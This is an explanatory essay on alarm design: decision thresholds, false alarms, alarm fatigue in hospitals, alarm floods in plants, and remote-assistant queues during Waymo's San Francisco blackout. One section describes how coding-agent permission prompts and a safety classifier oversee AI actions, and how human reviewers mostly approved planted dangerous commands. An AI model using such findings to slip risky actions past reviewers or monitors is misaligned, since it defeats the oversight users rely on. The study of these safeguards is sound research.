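Mistakes are unavoidable when safe and dangerous cases can produce the same evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a simplified example in which healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 means the eye has glaucoma, but an eye with a reading of 25 could be healthy or have glaucoma. Any cutoff a doctor chooses between 10 and 40 will misclassify some eyes.

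Swets and colleagues also give illustrative figures for mammography. A radiologist who follows up every case with more than a 5% chance of cancer might catch 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of women without cancer. At a 2% threshold, the radiologist would catch 95% of cancers but alarm 50% of women without cancer.

Lowering the threshold makes the radiologist quicker to suspect cancer, but no better at telling the two groups apart. The standard measure of that ability is sensitivity, or $d'$:

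$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of zero. The radiologist's $d'$ is 1.68 at the 5% threshold and 1.64 at the 2% threshold, which is practically the same. Catching more cancers without alarming more healthy women would take better evidence, such as a sharper image.

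### What each mistake costs

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a machine estimates the probability of danger as $p$. An alert is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Silence is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. If correct decisions cost nothing, an alert is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, or

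$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for an alert is a 50% chance of trouble. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general formula in which correct decisions can also have costs. If a true alert still leaves the operator with a cost of $C_{\text{hit}}$, and correct silence is free, the threshold becomes

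$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{hit}}}.$$

Suppose a robot loses 1 minute to a needless stop and 50 minutes to a crash. If a true alert lets the operator prevent the crash by stopping for a minute, the threshold is 1/50, almost the same as before. But if alerts come so late that the robot still needs 40 minutes of repairs, the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9%, because interrupting the operator then saves only 10 minutes.

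The consequences of an error can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $10 payment only if the chance is above 40%. By the same reasoning, a coding agent should ask permission at a much lower probability of error before deleting a customer database than before deleting a temporary file.

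The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. At a 2% threshold, an agent as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was on programming tasks would typically raise no alert. If a classifier's probabilities are too extreme but still rank cases correctly, Elkan recommends moving the threshold to the raw score that corresponds to the right probability.

For collision warnings, the threshold also affects how much time the driver has to react. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that an earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary. The sensor may have been wrong, or the hazard may disappear by itself.

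Designers could let operators choose their own thresholds, but operators may not choose well. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* describes an experiment in which people's choices were not optimal whatever information they had. Their choices were closest to optimal when they knew how likely a fault was with and without an alert.

### Why most alerts can be false when the threshold is right

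With a threshold of 1/51, about 50 out of every 51 alerts that only just qualify will be false. This is intended, because the threshold is based on one miss being as bad as 50 false alarms. An alert with a 10% chance of being true is well worth raising, even though nine out of ten alerts like it will be false.

As with the bridge drone's cable detector, the share of alerts that are true also depends on the base rate. If $b$ is the base rate, $H$ the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

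$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}.$$

Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a detector raises an alert in 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 cases, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangers and raise 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, would be correct.

A perfect hit rate would barely change this figure, because it would add only one true alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of true alerts to about half. When danger is rare, engineers therefore have to reduce false alarms in safe cases if they want a larger share of alerts to be true.

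If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, this detector is far better than none, provided people act on its alerts. Its 99 hits prevent as much harm as 4,950 false alarms would cause, and it raises only 999 false alarms. But an alert's 9% chance of being true is an average, so some alerts may have less than a 2% chance, and dropping those would make the detector even better.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Radar had become cheap and reliable, and engineers had built alarms with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. But because collisions are rare, few of the warnings would precede one. Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that drivers' dislike of false warnings could make the systems less effective.

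Air traffic controllers already work with alarms like this. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports the worst case among these studies, a system covering upper airspace in West Africa that issued 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, 313 of which experts classified as false. Both a low base rate and technical problems contributed.

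### Responding to alerts and trusting silence

Operators depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance means taking the action an alert indicates, and reliance on silence means assuming all is well because there is no alert. Joachim Meyer suggested this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

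In Meyer's analysis, a rational operator's compliance with alerts depends only on how often alerts are true, and their reliance on silence depends only on how often silence is correct. False alarms should therefore make people respond to alerts more slowly or ignore some. Misses should make people check for danger when the alarm is silent, which takes attention from their other work.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this prediction on 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the reading left a safe range. The safe range changed on every trial. After 20 practice trials, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the reading left the safe range in 40 of them.

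One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught every failure but sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | Alerts that were true | Silences that were correct | Average response time after a true alert |
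|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s |
| False alarms only | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s |
| Misses only | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s |

False alarms reduced compliance, as predicted. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took about four times as long to respond to true alerts as those with the perfect alarm. They were also slower than students with no alarm, who took 0.91 seconds to notice the same failures. Misses had no significant effect on how quickly students responded to alerts.

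To measure reliance on silence, Dixon and colleagues looked at how well students tracked the target before any alert or failure. The average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone alarm and 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other two groups each averaged 131 or less. Nothing was ever wrong when the false-alarm-prone alarm was silent, so the students using it could have ignored the gauge at those times. Their poor tracking suggests that they kept watching the gauge anyway.

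One possible explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and make people distrust the whole alarm. Another is that the students were reading the gauge in advance to judge the next alert quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because the students' responses were slow. But reading this gauge took some calculation, and people could prepare for an alert and still take time to check it. The experiment can't settle the question because each group had eight students, and the researchers excluded one student for very poor tracking.

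A later experiment made the two kinds of mistake equally noticeable. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red light signalled a threat or a green light signalled none. After every trial, the students learned whether they had been right. For two of the four groups, the green light was correct 90% of the time, while the red light was correct either 75% or 95% of the time.

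Students whose red light was right 95% of the time put some trust in the green light. Those whose red light was right only 75% of the time showed no sign of using the green light, although it was just as accurate. In the other two groups, the green light's accuracy varied instead, and this did not affect how people responded to the red one. The fact that false alarms are more noticeable than misses can't easily explain this result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them unwilling to trust the absence of an alarm.

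Other results fit Meyer's prediction better. In an experiment with 125 people, reported in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), participants adjusted their responses to alerts and to silence separately. Schuler also describes work by Gérard and Manzey in which people were very sensitive to misses. Reducing the share of true alerts from 90% to 70% lowered unchecked compliance by about 25%. Reducing the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% had the same effect on unchecked reliance on silence.

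False alarms are not always more harmful than misses. In experiments by Wickens and Colcombe that Schuler summarizes, student pilots did better with an alarm that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. Misses clearly make operators rely less on the alarm's silence as a sign that all is well. False alarms can have the same effect, but not in every task.

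### Is a poor alarm worse than none?

The students whose alarm was prone to false alerts would have done better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that an aid has to be about 70% reliable before it helps. This is overall reliability, which counts the times the aid was correctly silent as well as its true alerts.

*Separation Management*, a report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon reached this figure. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. A comparison scored 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if it made it significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of reliability. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability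 of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Scoring by statistical significance discards information. A large benefit in a small study can score 0, while a tiny benefit in a large study scores 1. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the size of each effect, measured in standard deviations. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and left out several of the original studies because they lacked a suitable comparison without an aid. Their fitted line was

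$$d = 7.11 \times \text{reliability} - 4.64,$$

where $d$ is the benefit of the aid. It crosses zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%.

Even this interval depends heavily on a few experiments. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and the same research group ran both on similar tasks. One was the experiment with the joystick and gauge. Without these two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point. Aids of similar reliability also had very different effects. One that was 60% reliable worsened performance by 2.4 standard deviations on one measure, while one that was 67% reliable in another study improved it by 3.2.

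The evidence supports the claim that more reliable aids tend to help more, but not the use of 70% as the minimum reliability for a new alarm, especially when danger is rare. The detector that was right in 9% of its alerts has an overall reliability of 99%. An alarm that never sounds would be right in 99.9% of the same cases, because it would be wrong only about the 100 dangers.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed Conflict Probe, a program that warns US air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The program's reliability was above the 39–72% interval when they gave it credit for not alerting on a large set of aircraft pairs that never came into conflict, and below the interval when they didn't. They also could not find a minimum acceptable share of true alerts, because in their data this share was not reliably related to how much an aid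 helped.

Schuler pooled 22 studies to estimate when people stop following an aid unquestioningly and start checking it. For alerts, people switched when about 70% were true, and for silences, when about 60% were correct. Both figures describe what people do. Wickens and Dixon's figure, also about 70%, is easy to confuse with the first but concerns whether the aid improves performance. Schuler's estimates are rough, since only three of the studies reported how often people checked alerts and only two reported how often they checked silences.

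### When earlier alerts change the response

The cost rule treats each alert separately, so it assumes that operators will respond to the thousandth alert as they did to the first, even if many earlier alerts were false. If false alarms reduce compliance, lowering the threshold also makes operators less likely to act on the true alerts that the machine would have raised anyway.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a machine with the hit and false-alarm rates from the mammography figures makes 2,000 runs, 100 of them dangerous. A miss causes a loss of 50 units, and responding to a false alarm causes a loss of one.

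| Threshold | Alerts | Share that are true | Total cost if the operator acts on every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 460 | 17% | 1,380 |
| 2% | 1,045 | 9% | 1,200 |

The cost rule favours the 2% threshold, which has the lower total cost if the operator acts on every alert. But if the 2% threshold leads the operator to ignore one alert in ten at random, its total cost rises to 1,580, and the 5% threshold is better as long as the operator still acts on all of its alerts. Under the same condition, ignoring one alert in 20 at the 2% threshold is enough to cancel its advantage. If the operator ignored one in ten at both thresholds, the 2% threshold would still be better, so the designer needs to know how much the extra false alarms would change the operator's response.

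People usually ignore alerts selectively. The students whose alarm was prone to false alerts agreed with 93% of true alerts and 35% of false ones, probably because they checked the gauge before answering. Checking preserved most of the hits but added more than a second per true alert. A one-second delay matters little to someone reviewing a computer file, but a car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres in a second.

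False alarms may have less effect on experienced operators who can see the danger for themselves. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the aircraft on radar, whereas a driver who is reading depends on the collision warning to notice the danger.

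## What do too many alerts do to the people who receive them?

Too many alerts can cause alarm fatigue or overload. Alarm fatigue sets in gradually, as when a nurse who has answered hundreds of false alarms becomes slower to answer the next one. Overload happens suddenly, when so many alerts arrive at once that even a fresh and willing operator can't deal with them all. More accurate alerts may reduce fatigue, but they don't prevent overload, because too many alerts can arrive at once even if all of them are true.

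### Alarms in intensive care

Much of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

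A nurse looking after two patients would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, and checking each one for a minute would take just over three hours, about a quarter of the shift. The review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports a higher share, 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time.

Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the alarms, all for abnormal heart rhythms, against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak at some electrodes, accounted for 5,725 of these alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

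Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can kill, but guidelines recommend drug treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Only 12 of the 168 true alarms for this rhythm were for episodes that long, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, and all 12 were life-threatening. So roughly one in 300 of these alarms, counting both true and false ones, signalled an emergency that needed treatment, but a nurse couldn't safely ignore any alarm.

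Some alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the standard limit of 130, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. To show the danger of not responding, they cite a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

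### Why people stop responding

Alarm fatigue has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. One is habituation, the automatic fading of a response to something repeated, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. Another is learned doubt, in which people find out that most alerts are false and sensibly give them less weight. The third is that people take alerts seriously but may lack the time to deal with them.

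| Explanation | What the response depends on | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | How often the person has met the same alert, whether true or false | A break, or a new sound or wording |
| Learned doubt | What share of past alerts were true or useful | A better record, even with the same sound |
| Lack of time | What else the person has to do at that moment | Fewer other tasks, or quicker checks |

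An experiment could separate habituation from learned doubt by giving everyone the same number of alerts but varying the share that are true. Hospital records rarely allow this comparison, because units with more alarms usually also have more false alarms and busier nurses.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for differences of this kind in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, software showed them about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

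Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also showed no decline over the months, though a decline would be expected if habituation were the main cause of low acceptance.

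The result for repeats fits learned doubt, since a reminder that a clinician has already considered is usually less informative. But the study is weaker evidence against lack of time as an explanation. The number of visits in a year is a poor measure of how rushed any one visit is, and a clinician who gets five reminders in one appointment has the same few minutes to deal with them all. The study doesn't rule out habituation either. Ancker and colleagues cite another study, in which doctors' response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That looks like habituation, although the doctors may also have learned that few of their patients were suitable.

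Making alarms quicker to check seems to help. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* compared nurses with and without a smartwatch that helped them check alarms. With the watch, the median time to respond to alarms that needed action fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3. This result fits the explanation that nurses respond slowly because they lack time. It also fits the explanation that they have learned to doubt alarms, because an alarm that is probably false is still worth checking if the check takes only a glance.

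Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed alert fatigue on irrelevant alerts, bad timing and time pressure. One participant considered the hospital's alerts so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Someone counting ignored alerts couldn't tell this person from an exhausted one. The difference matters to designers because changing the alarm's sound might regain an exhausted person's attention for a while, but it would give someone who doubts the alerts no reason to respond.

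### Do patients do better with fewer alarms?

Hospitals can easily reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them or switching some off, but it is harder to know how this affects patients. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of mobilisation alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), 18 hospital wards in Melbourne switched, at randomly chosen times, from their usual practice to using few or none of these alarms.

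Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians decided that the alarms would have to prevent two falls per 1,000 patient-days to justify their cost and disturbance. The trial then tested whether cutting the alarms could increase falls by more than that.

| Change from usual practice | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 patient-days | Upper limit (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Few alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 |
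| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 |

Wards that reduced their alarms narrowly passed the test, with an upper limit just below two. The result for wards that eliminated alarms was uncertain. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

Passing the test does not show that cutting alarms was harmless. Two extra falls per 1,000 patient-days would have meant about 300 extra falls over the trial's 157,000 patient-days. Wards assigned to use few alarms also met their target in only 22 of 45 monthly observations, and wards assigned to use none met theirs in 29 of 45. Pu and colleagues did not measure response times, so the trial can't show whether nurses answered the remaining alarms faster.

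The evidence on heart and breathing monitors is weaker. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a study by Clemenson and Tellson that widened the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43%, without compromising patient safety. However, the study did not assign patients at random, and rare harms are easy to miss.

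Another review, *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, describes a hospital that introduced a new monitoring system and adjusted its alarm limits four times, until it produced 2.3 alarms per patient per day. Emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and unexpected deaths all fell compared with the five months before the system arrived, but only the fall in emergency calls was statistically significant. Because the comparison was with the hospital's earlier practice, it can't show that patients do better with few alarms than with many. The system did operate at a tiny fraction of the alarm rate that Drew and colleagues recorded, although these patients were not in intensive care.

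### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Permission prompts can cause the same decline in response, called approval fatigue, in people who supervise AI coding agents. The largest test so far is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. In auto mode, a classifier instead examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking for manual approval.

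To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

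Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

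Adding a human reviewer would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

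This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but both habituation and learned doubt could explain it. Every earlier prompt in the session had been harmless, so each one gave testers more reason to expect the next to be harmless. If a tester started with no idea how often prompts were dangerous, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for updating such estimates, would put the chance of danger in the next prompt at 1 in 52, or about 2%, after 50 harmless ones. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would help distinguish the two explanations. If testers who had already caught one stayed watchful, learned doubt would be the better explanation.

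Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people who saw it early and people who saw it late, not a change measured in the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to see it late, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

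Fatigue can't be the whole problem, since even fresh reviewers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Giving people fewer prompts might bring them back to that rate, but that would still be a poor safeguard. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did better even with the briefest prompts, but judging requests was their only task and they saw unsafe ones far more often.

The setting may also have made the testers look worse than ordinary users. The code wasn't theirs, they had nothing to lose if a command damaged it, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. But people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful. The study also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

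Anthropic's data come from ordinary use instead of an artificial setting, but they are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were fine. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests they don't approve everything out of habit, though a plan is easier to understand than a command and offers more to disagree with. Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

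Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, however, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't make them safe, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which protects users even when both they and the classifier miss something. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes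 changes to live systems.

### Alarm floods

In a chemical plant or refinery, a single fault can overload an operator with alarms. If a valve sticks, the pressure behind it rises, the flow beyond it drops, and levels and temperatures drift out of range in one vessel after another. Each sensor sets off its own alarm. Most or all of these alarms may be accurate, but they have the same cause, and the operator has to find it while more alarms arrive.

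Engineers use the term "alarm flood" for a rate of alarms greater than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. This is the Institution of Chemical Engineers' (IChemE) summary of the usual definition, which draws on ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems, and Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) (*Alarm Systems*, fourth edition, 2024).

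According to the equipment supplier ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Another supplier, Emerson, says 12 alarms an hour is the most an operator can manage over the long term under EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2. Emerson adds that these targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guidance. A plant that meets these rules of thumb can still overload its operators if each alarm takes a long time to diagnose.

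Many plants were nowhere near the targets when the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared them with industry figures:

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

At the peak rate for power plants, an operator would get an alarm every 1.7 seconds, too fast for anyone to even read them. Daily averages can hide such bursts, because a plant with 144 alarms a day would meet the daily target even if all of them came within ten minutes.

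An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed a flood of alarms. A valve had stuck closed while the control system showed it as open. According to an accident report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the display screens made it hard for operators to work out what was wrong, and the disturbance set off more alarms than they could handle. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also lists the excessive number of alarms among the things that made the operators' response less effective. Other failures included poor maintenance and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

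A real disturbance set off the alarms in this flood, so better sensors would not have prevented it. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* lists prioritising and suppressing alarms among the subjects that need guidance. A system could, for example, hide the low-flow alarms that follow from a closed valve and show only the valve's alarm. Engineers would have to work out in advance which alarms follow from which faults. At Milford Haven, the valve's reported position was wrong, so a system that relied on it would not have hidden any alarms.

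### How many robots can one operator help?

An operator who supervises a fleet of robots faces requests for help instead of sensor alarms. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. If a robot can work alone for a time $NT$ (the neglect time) before it needs help, and each period of help takes a time $IT$ (the interaction time), then

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

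If each robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can manage ten robots (a fan-out of ten), because the other nine work while the operator helps one.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for the company's fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants answer questions from the cars but don't watch them continuously. If every car were on the road and each question took one minute, the cars would have to drive about 42 minutes between questions for the assistants to keep up.

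Outsiders can't check how long the cars go between questions. US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to disclose it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

The fan-out formula also assumes that robots take turns. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some come while the operator is busy and have to wait. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, one operator answers them in order, and each takes exactly a time $s$. The operator is busy for a fraction $\rho = \lambda s$ of the time, and the average wait before the operator starts on a request is

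$$W = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1 - \rho)}.$$

With 50 one-minute requests an hour, the operator is busy for 50 minutes in every 60, or 83% of the time. That seems to leave some slack, but the average request already waits 2.5 minutes, and a few more requests make the wait much longer:

| One-minute requests per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0.5 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 2.5 minutes |
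| 55 | 92% | 5.5 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 29.5 minutes |
| 100 | All the time | Grows without limit |

At 100 requests an hour, the operator can answer only 60, so the queue grows by 40 every hour the surge lasts. If the surge ends after one hour and requests return to 50 an hour, the operator can clear only ten queued requests an hour and needs about four hours to clear the backlog.

### The San Francisco blackout

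On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply, adding to the congestion.

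Waymo (2026) told California's regulator in a filing that signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to move it after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour.

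According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and emergency dispatchers trying to report blocked roads called the company's hotline 31 times. The dispatchers spent most of their time on those calls on hold, including much of one 53-minute call.

Reports of stopped cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. This fits the queue arithmetic, but some people may have reported problems late, and the cars still had to get off the streets.

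Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that what happened during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Each car's request for confirmation may have been reasonable by itself. Waymo says it adopted these requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

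### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

Companies can staff a large fleet efficiently when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because some cars need help while others don't. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, for an average of ten requests a minute. If the cars' needs are independent, the standard deviation is only about three, so 20 assistants who each answer one request a minute will almost always keep up.

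A common cause breaks this assumption. If $N$ cars each need help with probability $p$, and $r$ is the correlation between any two cars' needs, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N p (1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\,r]}.$$

With 1,000 cars, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about three to about ten. Adding cars doesn't help much, because requests with a shared cause rise together instead of averaging out.

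In a blackout, the requests are far more correlated. If 300 of the 1,000 cars request help within the same minute, the 20 assistants need 15 minutes to answer them, even with no other requests. With the usual ten new requests a minute, they need about half an hour. A manager who looked only at the yearly average would see no reason to hire more assistants, because 300 extra requests hardly change an average based on more than five million.

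Delays can also create more requests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some Waymo cars were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor sorting and assignment of requests may have made the delays worse than the shortage of assistants alone would have. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, answering the cars behind it first won't get them moving. A system that treats each car separately can't account for this.

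The order in which operators answer requests also affects people outside the fleet. A car blocking an ambulance should get help before one blocking an empty side street, even if its request arrived later. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had created a way to prioritise such problems. It declined to say how many remote operators it had for the cars in operation, or when it would have more capacity.

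Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can recognize a blackout sooner. It can also mark the affected area so that cars there request confirmation less often. This replaces many separate questions with one decision about the whole area, which saves time, but a wrong decision affects every car there.

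These measures are specific to power cuts. In November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Nobody can list every common cause in advance, so what a car does while it waits also matters. A car that can pull over and park can wait half an hour for an answer without blocking an ambulance.

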